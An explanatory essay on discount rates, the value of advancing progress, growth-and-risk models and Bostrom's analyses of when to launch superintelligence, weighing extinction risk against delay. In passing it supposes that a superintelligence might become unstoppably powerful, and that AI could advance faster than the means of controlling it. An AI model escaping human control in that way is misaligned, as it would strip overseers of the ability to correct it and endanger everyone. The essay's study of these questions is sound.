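The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey set δ to zero in the main part of his 1928 paper on saving. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that this may not have been his own view. In a piece published in 1931, Ramsey wrote that the world will eventually cool and everything will die, but that this is so far off that its present value at compound discount is almost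 nothing.

Derek Parfit thought that timing in itself made no moral difference. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he answers six arguments for discounting future effects, mostly by pointing out that they rely on something only roughly correlated with distance in time. Distant effects may be less likely, or may fall on richer people. He says we should then discount for improbability or wealth, and that discounting by date instead will lead to mistakes. Our obligations also tend to weaken with physical distance, since our families and fellow citizens tend to live near us, but nobody proposes to care less about people at a rate of n percent per yard.

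Parfit also objects to what discounting implies. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than 280 million deaths in 400 years. (He writes "a billion", but that would take about 425 years.) Even at 1%, a contemporary of Aristotle should have considered one death in Athens worse than the deaths of everybody alive today. The philosopher John Broome also rejects pure discounting, and Ord describes this as the consensus among moral philosophers. Ord adds that people choosing between earlier and later benefits for others, rather than for themselves, are roughly indifferent to the timing.

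Defenders of discounting generally don't claim that later wellbeing is worth less in itself. Some appeal to special relationships. Parents may favour their own children, so perhaps the present generation may favour its own children over more distant descendants. Mogensen takes this idea seriously, though he accepts that on this view distance in the family tree ultimately matters, rather than distance in time.

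Beard and Kaczmarek appeal to the direction of causation instead. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, A and B, connected by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Miners in either shaft can help the injured in B, but only miners in A can help the injured in A. If everyone in A cared equally about both groups, the injured in B would get more than their share of help, so people in A should give some priority to their own shaft. The present is like shaft A, because later people can help one another but can't help us. They add that if we always acted wherever our help did the most good, early generations would carry an unfair share of the burden.

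This is a decent reason to leave later people some of the problems they can solve themselves. It doesn't work for extinction, because there would be no later people to solve anything. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that we should still prevent existential catastrophe, and suggest that discounting might even strengthen the case for preventing it relative to maximising future wellbeing. But they present Bostrom's 2003 paper as an argument for reaching technological maturity as fast as possible, a conclusion he considers and rejects. In the trade-off he discusses, between reducing risk and avoiding delay, a constant discount rate favours speed.

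A discount that stops growing would not change Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed. Parfit allows that we might care more about our children than our grandchildren, but doubts that we should care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. Suppose that everyone beyond the tenth generation counts for a hundredth as much as we do, and that settlement begins after that. The losses from delay and from catastrophe both shrink by a factor of a hundred, so reducing risk by one percentage point is still worth over ten million years of delay. Special relationships could therefore justify a strong preference for the people near us in time, but to overturn the ranking, a discount would have to keep compounding for thousands or millions of years after settlement, among people who are all strangers to us.

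## Is faster progress ever the better choice?

Faster progress gives humanity an earlier start, which is the benefit Bostrom weighs against safety, but it can also make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. By Bostrom's reasoning, the effect on risk should matter far more than the earlier start, so someone who accepts his argument could still favor faster progress if it reduced that risk.

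### What is a head start worth?

Ord separates two things that people call speeding up progress. An *advancement* brings every later stage of humanity's progress forward by a fixed amount of time, such as one year. A *speed-up* makes progress permanently faster, so we achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Bostrom's argument concerns advancements and their opposite, delays.

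On Ord's graph of humanity's value over time, a one-year advancement slides the future part of the curve one year to the left. This cuts off the first year, which would have been at roughly today's level. If humanity's end date stays where it was, a year opens up at the far end, at whatever level humanity has reached by then. The advancement is therefore worth approximately

(v_end − v_now) × years gained,

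where v_now is the value of a year at today's level and v_end the value of a year at the final level. The length of the future doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose this century is worth 1 unit, the next is worth 4, and the three after that are worth 10 each, after which humanity dies out. The total is 35. If we skip ahead by a century and the end date doesn't move, we get one century worth 4 and four worth 10, for a total of 44, a gain of 9. But suppose humanity dies out because of something it invents. Skipping ahead then brings the invention forward too, and the total is 4 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 34, because we lose this century's 1 unit and gain nothing in return.

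If the good period lasts a million centuries instead of three, skipping ahead by a century still gains 9 or loses 1. But multiplying the chance of survival by 1.01 is now worth about 100,000, up from 0.35.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord argues that whether it is good to speed up progress in general depends on what eventually ends humanity. The end date is fixed if we last until the Sun burns out or an asteroid hits us, but faster progress brings it closer if we destroy ourselves with a weapon, use up our resources or sink into decadence. Economists tend to miss this problem because their models let progress continue forever, so there is always more progress to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad, only that centuries of rising living standards don't show whether speeding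 it up is good.

We don't need to be sure that the end date is fixed, though. In the example, any chance above 10% gives skipping ahead a positive expected value. Ord thinks this is a promising way to rescue the case for progress. It should especially appeal to total utilitarians, who expect a year in a settled galaxy to be worth vastly more than ten times a year today, so even a small chance of a fixed end date would be enough.

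Speed-ups look more powerful because their effect can grow with the length of the future, but if humanity spends most of its time on a plateau, reaching it faster adds little. If a 1% speed-up also brings humanity's end forward, it loses about 1% of the future's total value. It is also hard to cause a speed-up that wouldn't have happened anyway. At least five societies invented farming independently, so the first farmers probably only made it arrive earlier. Ord suggests that the phonetic alphabet is a better candidate because it arose only once.

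### Objections to Ord's model, and an older argument

Ord's critics point out that nobody can advance science, politics and morality all at the same rate. Ord replies that his result still matters, because if advancing every field equally would be bad and advancing some of them would be good, then advancing only the others is likely to be even worse than advancing them all.

A second objection is that the effects of ordinary good works, such as health programmes, seem to fade within a few centuries at most, so there is little reason to expect a head start to last for millions of years. Ord answers that he is imagining the whole state of the world arriving early. If the world of the year 1000 had existed in 999, it is hard to see why later developments would not also have come a year early.

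Someone who thinks the suffering on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives might want to skip the present year even if nothing replaced it. Ord accepts this but notes that it is not the usual argument for progress. Others argue that a society that stops advancing will decline. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stasis, but fear of stalling is a reason to raise growth when it is low, and gives little reason to raise it further.

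The philosopher William MacAskill objected that some delays could be much longer than a year. He said a collapse to pre-agricultural technology might set progress back thousands of years, and Ord agreed. But 10,000 years is only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. The much greater danger in such a collapse is that humanity never recovers.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued years before Ord's essay that progress has little effect on very long-term outcomes. He thinks people underrate how much growth will benefit the next few generations, but it can't continue indefinitely. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth went on at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as our entire society. Christiano concludes that our distant descendants will live in a "saturated"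 world, where progress has run its course. He says that if someone had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the years from 1800 to 1900 would have been much more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a century sooner.

Ord thinks this shows that reducing risk matters more than advancing progress. Advancing progress could still be very valuable if it adds a year at a plateau of billions of settled worlds.

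One reader objected to Christiano that the timing of some threats, such as asteroids, doesn't depend on our progress, and that a more advanced civilisation has a better chance of surviving them. Christiano puts such threats at less than 0.01% a year and considers the effect small. That is fair if we compare them with man-made dangers, but the effect isn't small compared with the benefit of starting settlement earlier. One published estimate puts the natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. If getting to safety a year early spared us a year of risk at that upper limit, our chance of survival would rise by about one in a million. Starting settlement a year early would save only about a billionth of the starlight available over a billion years. So even if we consider natural threats alone, hurrying might do a thousand times more good by shortening our exposure to danger than by starting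 settlement early.

### How long should we wait before taking a one-off risk?

Asteroids and existing stockpiles of nuclear weapons are *background risks*, which accumulate for as long as we remain in our present state. A *transition risk* is a one-off danger from introducing a particular technology. (In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls these state risks and step risks.) Hurrying reduces background risk because we spend less time exposed, but it may increase transition risk because we have less time to prepare.

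Consider a technology that would end all background risk if we introduced it successfully, but might destroy us in the attempt. An impartial planner wants to maximise the chance that humanity survives. Let b be the background hazard (the risk per year) and r(t) the transition risk if we introduce the technology after t years. We have to survive the wait and then the transition, so our chance of getting through both is

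P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − r(t)).

Differentiating P shows that waiting slightly longer helps as long as

(yearly fall in r) / (1 − r) > b.

The planner should therefore wait until the yearly fall in transition risk, divided by the chance of success, equals the background hazard.

Suppose that introducing the technology today carries a transition risk of 20%, that this risk falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year as people learn to make the technology safer, and that the background hazard is 0.1% a year. At first, waiting reduces the transition risk by two percentage points a year. Relative to the 80% chance of success, that is a gain of 2.5% a year, or 25 times the background hazard, so going ahead immediately would be reckless. The relative gain from waiting falls to the level of the background hazard after 30 years, when the transition risk is about 1%. Introducing the technology then gives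 a 96% chance of survival, compared with 80% for going ahead immediately and 90% for waiting a century.

| Background hazard per year | Rate at which transition risk falls | Best wait | Transition risk accepted | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% a year | 53 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% a year | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1% a year | 79 years | 9% | 84% |
| 1% | 10% a year | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
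| 2.5% | 10% a year | none | 20% | 80% |

The planner has so far ignored the lives that delay costs. If we include them, each year of waiting also uses up a billionth of a billion-year future, so we add one billionth to the background hazard. In the 30-year example, this brings the best date forward by about five minutes. Bostrom's trillions of lost lives per second do almost nothing to the decision, while raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% cuts the wait by 22 years. (A planner who counted only people now alive would also have to count their own deaths while they waited.)

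Rivals who follow this rule may accept more risk than an impartial planner would. A government that cares mainly about its own survival, and sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, will use 1% as its background hazard. It will go ahead once the transition risk falls to 9%, whereas the planner would wait until it fell to 1%. If researchers then find a way to cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government may launch at once, exposing everyone else to a risk that the planner would have waited to reduce.

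The example also assumes that safety improves just because time passes. Somebody has to do the work, and a pause in which nobody does it only adds background risk. Success also might not end all other dangers. If it removed only half the background risk, there would be less reason to hurry.

### Can economic growth make us safer?

The waiting rule takes the background hazard as given. Economists have asked how the danger might change as a society gets richer.

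Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, adds life and death to a standard growth model. In one version, almost every new idea makes people richer, but each has a small chance of killing everyone. Suppose that doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to her wellbeing, as economists often assume. As she gets richer, another thousand pounds then matters less to her, while her life becomes worth more. For preferences like these, Jones finds that safety eventually matters more than growth. The best growth rate may be far below what is feasible, and in some cases it falls to zero.

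All the danger in this game comes from new ideas, so a society that stops inventing is safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, allows for danger from what society already does. Some people produce consumption goods and others produce safety. The hazard is proportional to

C^ε / H^β,

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects risk. If ε equals β, doubling both outputs leaves the hazard unchanged. If ε is somewhat larger, growth is dangerous in itself, but a rich society can still bring the hazard down by moving more and more of its workers into safety. If ε is much larger, it can't keep up.

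In the middle case, risk rises and then falls as the economy grows, a pattern called an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from a similar hypothesis about pollution, which may rise as a poor country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. Faster growth makes the next few years more dangerous, but it also makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, which can lower the total risk.

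The philosopher David Thorstad raises two main objections in *High risk, low reward*. First, he says most people who are pessimistic about existential risk don't think consumption is the main cause. They fear rogue AI and engineered pandemics, which come from advances in technology. In the model, technology helps produce both consumption and safety, so Aschenbrenner's proofs about consumption may not apply to technology. Second, Thorstad doubts that societies will spend the right amount on safety. A country that pays to prevent human extinction gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it would rather let others pay, and politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to think about the distant future.

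Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model with technology as the source of danger. They first assume that there is no safety policy and that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to get through 50 years' worth of development, with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, before it is safe. Its chance of surviving is about 61%. If it moves twice as fast, it spends 25 years in danger, and the chance rises to 78%. If advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make it more likely.

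Faster progress can still do harm in that last case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask only whether a catastrophe ever happens, but a total utilitarian also cares when it happens. If we are bound to destroy ourselves at a certain level of technology, we lose good years by getting there sooner, as in the example with the moving end date.

They then add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. For a given level of sacrifice, better technology always raises the hazard, but the planner sacrifices more as people get richer. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting. The prospect of growth also makes the planner more careful beforehand, because there is more to lose.

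Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism. It deals with his point about consumption but not his point about politics, and they concede that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough. A commenter in a forum thread on the earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that fear of conquest can drive governments to build dangerous weapons however rich their citizens are. If that's right, wealth alone won't produce the fall in risk that the model predicts.

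The result also depends on all technologies advancing together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. In this case, humanity may survive indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough, but faster growth makes the hazards add up without limit, and extinction is certain.

The effect of speed also depends on transition risk, the danger that comes from running each new experiment. If that danger is the same whenever we run the experiment, going faster brings it forward but leaves the total risk unchanged. If running many experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous, going faster raises the total. There may then be a safest rate of growth, above which speed does more harm than good. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that this rate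 is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the rate stays above zero as long as there is any background risk.

Some readers still think stopping growth would be safer. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* expects that if growth halted for 1,000 years, the hazard would drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. That depends on how much of today's risk comes from new research and how much from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles, which would remain. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that if further growth would first raise risk very high, it might be better to stop growing.

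A total utilitarian would choose permanent stagnation only if further progress were extremely dangerous. Suppose the risk of extinction today is only 1 in 10,000 a year. If we stopped progressing permanently and the risk stayed the same, we would last 10,000 years on average. If we continued and had just a 10% chance of reaching a safe future lasting a billion years, we could expect 100 million years. She would therefore reject permanent stagnation, though she might well accept a long pause to find a safer way to progress.

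Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tries to quantify the danger for one field, synthetic biology. He compares the historical benefits of science to health and income with forecasts of the harm from engineered viruses. The forecasts come from a tournament of 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", who have a good record on short-term predictions. If we assume civilisation will survive, the benefits of faster science far outweigh the harm. But the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures imply that anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of current welfare should not want to accelerate science.

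If that threshold is inversely proportional to the forecast risk, it would be about 14,000 years on the superforecasters' figures. Bostrom's utilitarian values the future at far more than either threshold, so she should oppose faster science on both sets of forecasts, unless it also shortens the dangerous period. Clancy considers that possibility separately.

### Which technologies should come first?

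These models mostly treat progress as a single quantity. In 2002, Bostrom proposed that we try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect us, which he called differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than changing the speed of research as a whole.

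Holding back dangerous technology may be hard. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy might delay a technology for perhaps half a decade. Clancy, who quotes him, thinks a delay of several years could still be valuable if advanced AI might soon provide better defences. In the 30-year example, the first five years of waiting reduce the transition risk from 20% to 12% but add about half a percentage point of background risk.

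A protective technology can also be dangerous. Technology that could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. *High risk, low reward* notes that leading pessimists about existential risk, including Ord, advise against developing this technology because the risk of misuse is greater than the risk from asteroids.

The order matters most for technologies that would transform all the others. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to his paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom (2003) considers whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, which he defines as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He says it would probably develop every technology we can now foresee, including self-reproducing space probes and weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. It could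 therefore end some of today's background risks and bring space settlement closer. But it might also become unstoppably powerful, so he considers it crucial to give it motives friendly to humans.

Suppose that superintelligence and atomically precise weapons each carry a 10% transition risk, and that a friendly superintelligence would protect us from the weapons. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If the weapons come first, we have to survive them unaided and then survive the arrival of superintelligence, so the total risk is 19%. This is a reason to develop superintelligence before the weapons, but not to develop it before anyone knows how to make it friendly, because rushing could easily add more than the nine percentage points of risk that the better order avoids.

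### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that began in 2022, want civilisation to capture ever more energy and spread intelligence through the universe, so they think people should build technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Bostrom describes the same enormous future but argues that total utilitarians should put safety before speed.

The size of that future can't justify their conclusion by itself, since it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction alike. An accelerationist who accepts this must also claim either that speed reduces the risk or that slowing down can't reduce it. The growth models give some support to the first claim. *AI acceleration*, a post in the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to suggest that faster progress may be safer. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument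 is about technology advancing across the board. If AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it, we would be closer to their counterexample.

The same post mentions the danger that an authoritarian state might get superintelligence first and use it to stay in power permanently. This is a reason for one country to stay ahead of another, which it could also do if both slowed down. A race between them speeds everyone up and leaves the country in front less time to be careful.

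Many other advocates of progress don't appeal to cosmic stakes. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* reports that they commonly react to longtermism by saying that nobody has any idea what the distant future holds, let alone can influence it. They want to reverse the slowdown in technological and economic progress over the past fifty years or so.

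## What follows if only existing people count?

Bostrom ends his 2003 paper by dropping the premise that adding happy people makes the world better. He imagines a utilitarian who adds up the wellbeing only of people who exist now or will exist. She doesn't count an unused star as a loss, because the people it could have supported never exist and so nobody is worse off.

A person-affecting utilitarian also counts people who "will come to exist," but Bostrom explains in a footnote why this adds hardly anyone to the people alive today. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, since a different sperm or egg would have produced somebody else. An action that makes a large difference to the future also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so before long the people who exist are different from those who would have existed without it. Suppose one policy leads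 to a rich world in 2150 and another to a poor one. Nobody born in the poor world can complain that we made them worse off, because under the other policy they would never have been born.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Bostrom takes it to mean that our large-scale choices typically leave no future person better or worse off, and that this utilitarian has no general moral reason to prefer one set of future people to another. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which may become people whose lives we can affect.

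### What do existing people stand to lose?

If nobody alive in 2003 survives long enough to use much of the universe's resources, sudden extinction would mean that those six billion people lose an average of about 40 years of life each. Bostrom calls this a large disaster but puts it "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not dominate everything else, and what a person should work on would depend on where they could do the most good.

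On these figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 60 million lives in expectation, about as many people as now die worldwide in a year. That comes to 2.4 billion years of life. A health charity that could add a year to somebody's life for $100 would need $240 billion to do as much good, so the risk reduction would be the better buy only if it cost less than that. A total utilitarian, who also counts future people, would favor it at almost any price.

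Bostrom then questions the assumption that nobody alive will benefit from space settlement. Superintelligent machines might arrive within our natural lifetimes, or researchers might learn to halt and reverse ageing. He argues that even readers who distrust the futurists predicting these breakthroughs should give them at least about a 1% chance of coming in time, because technological forecasts have a poor record.

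A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth ten million years in expectation, which makes the ordinary loss of 40 years look trivial. But this requires a person's wellbeing to keep rising as she gets more resources, and Bostrom admits that whether it would "is not obvious". Extra money does much less for people once they have met their basic needs, and Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. Bostrom replies that advanced technology might let people turn resources into wellbeing in new ways, by expanding their minds and prolonging their lives indefinitely. He sees no clear reason why the value of more life and greater mental powers must fall off sharply.

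Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to someone's wellbeing. Making her a trillion times richer then adds only twelve times that amount, and a 1% chance of such wealth is worth about an eighth of a single tenfold increase. Her stake in the cosmic future is astronomical only if very long or greatly enhanced lives are exceptions to this pattern.

If people alive today could live long enough to see humanity settle space, a person-affecting utilitarian has a much stronger reason to prevent existential catastrophe, because it would destroy their chance of an enormous benefit. But she also has a reason to hurry that a total utilitarian lacks, since those people benefit only if settlement happens within their lifetimes. Bostrom says she must weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe that destroys the species.

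Somewhat under 1% of the world's people die each year, so a one-year delay lowers existing people's chance of benefiting by a little less than one percentage point. If humanity is otherwise likely to survive, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of just over a year. Bostrom estimated that the same cut is worth a delay of more than ten million years to a total utilitarian.

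### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), applies the person-affecting view to superintelligence. Bostrom is responding partly to calls to ban the development of superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans across the board). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

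*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of existing people. Bostrom leaves the "impersonal" view, which also counts possible future generations, for later work, but he adds in a note at the top of the online version that this analysis "might never get done". He also sets aside considerations he calls arcane, including aliens, infinite ethics, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. He says that the paper's analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in the same note he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

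His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he takes people to have an average of 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

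(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

More generally, let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ her yearly chance after a successful launch. If these chances stay constant, her life expectancy is 1/m₀ or 1/m₁. Let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is better for her if x is below

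1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence fails to stop ageing and raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold is 33% if quality of life stays the same and 67% if it doubles. So even a fairly modest medical benefit would justify a one-in-three chance of killing everybody if the alternative is never to launch.

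### When should existing people want to launch?

In practice, people could also launch later, after making the technology safer. Suppose that P, the probability that a launch kills everyone, falls over time. If people wait a year, each percentage point by which P falls gives them 14 more years of life on average. But each person has a chance m₀ of dying during the year, and if she does, she loses the (1 − P)/m₁ years that she could have expected from an immediate launch. On the other side of the ledger, she lives through the year of waiting, or most of it. Dividing everything by 1,400 years, waiting is worthwhile as long as

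yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix. He writes a person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first term covers life before the launch and the second covers life after it. Differentiating gives the rule above. If P starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

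t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this comes out negative.

In the earlier example, the technology's transition risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. At first, a year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, an expected gain of 28 years of life. It also carries a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and missing an 80% chance of 1,400 years, an expected loss of 28 years. These cancel, so the only net gain from waiting is the year of life before the launch. The best wait is about three and a half months, when the risk is still above 19%.

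The impartial planner waited about 30 years and launched at a risk of 1%. Existing people would use almost the same rule, but with their own 2.5% annual chance of dying in place of humanity's background risk of 0.1% a year. In the model, 53% of them would die during a 30-year wait, and their average life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 676. But if they launched after three and a half months, humanity's chance of surviving would be 81% instead of 96%.

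The wait of three and a half months depends heavily on a simplification, a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate fits an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die in old age, so far fewer will die in the next few years than at a constant 2.5%. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. If the rule uses 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the best wait is about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to 7%. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The 97% threshold doesn't change, since it depends only on average life expectancy.

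Bostrom also considers other rates of safety progress and finds that the longest waits come when progress is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If safety barely improves, waiting achieves little, so people should launch soon or not at all. If it improves very quickly, they don't need to wait long. With a 50% initial risk, they should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and wait 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

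### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10% each year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. A yearly fall of 10% is a continuous rate of about 10.5%, and using that rate instead of 10% lengthens the wait at 20% risk from three and a half months to eight.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
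|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to more life | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours delay here when only length of life counts, although it favoured speed in the total utilitarian's trade-off. This is because most of the benefit of a successful launch comes centuries later, while a catastrophe would kill people now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting therefore lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

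If life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting favours speed, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately at every level of risk. Someone who expected such a life would care only about her chance of reaching it, so she would still wait while safety improved faster than she risked dying. With a 3% discount rate and launch risk falling by 10% a year, she should wait whenever that risk is above about 34%.

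Bostrom allows for diminishing returns because few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. He uses a typical estimate from health economics, that doubling someone's discounted total of good years makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. They would then accept the bet only if their chance of winning were above 60%. This lengthens the waits slightly. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people who start with a risk of 20% to 80% should still launch when the risk has fallen to between 18% and 21%.

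### Whose interests count for more?

The best launch date varies widely from person to person. Under the rule above, with a 20% risk falling at a continuous 10% a year, somebody with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost four years. Somebody with 10 years left should want to launch immediately, even if the risk were 49%. Bostrom notes that poor, sick and unhappy people also have more to gain and less to lose than comfortable people.

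Many philosophers are prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should generally want an earlier launch than utilitarians who count only existing people, because the old and the sick have less life left and can't wait for a safer one. He finds that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

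Giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for haste if being badly off means having few years left, because the old then come first. If it means having lived only a short time so far, the young come first, and they can wait. Bostrom rejects the second idea. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

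Bostrom gives more attention to the view that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little by living much longer. On this view, a successful launch is worth less, the young could lose years they would otherwise almost certainly get, and the best launch date is considerably later. He suspects that the view appeals to us because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

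### The case for a late pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI becomes possible, followed by diminishing returns.

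In his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years, and over the next five years it falls by only another quarter to two-fifths of what is left. The best pause is often either 3.6 months or 1.3 years. Those are the points at which he assumes progress slows, so the lengths reflect his assumptions more than they show how long a real pause should last.

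If a late pause improves safety more than the same time spent earlier, it may be worth hurrying to the point where the pause can begin. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is due in five years, the risk of launching today would be 20%, and safety work lowers that risk by 10% a year until AGI arrives. If people can't change the date, they should pause for 3.6 months when AGI arrives, then launch at a risk of about 8%. If they could have AGI immediately, they should take it and pause for sixteen months. They would launch four years sooner, at a risk of about 10.5%.

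A total utilitarian would reject the trade in this example. Gaining those four years adds about two percentage points of existential risk, and by Bostrom's 2003 estimate she should accept a delay of over twenty million years to avoid that much risk.

Bostrom also models safety tests, each of which fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk. People don't know the risk in advance, so they do better by responding to the results than by fixing a launch date. The tests are useful only if whoever decides is willing to act on them. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, the tests delay the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after AGI becomes available and cut the average risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where AGI is available now, they bring the average launch forward by two years but slightly raise the risk.

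All these models assume that somebody can choose the date, but Bostrom describes several ways a real pause might go wrong. It could come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. It could push the work into secret or military programmes. Computers could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, which on this view would deprive existing people of nearly everything they hoped to gain. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its head start to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. It would be brief, since he thinks the current leaders are only a few months ahead.

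### Objections about future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, but calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He notes that in some cases an immediate launch is optimal in Bostrom's models even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. His main objection is that the analysis leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom states that he is only exploring the person-affecting perspective. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions when people attack them, even though he chose to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations.

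Many readers of the online version made similar complaints. One said the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance, because if only the present generation counts, and only AI can save it from death, then of course it should gamble heavily on AI. This reader considered the rest elaboration. Another expected people to quote the surgery metaphor as a general argument for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it.

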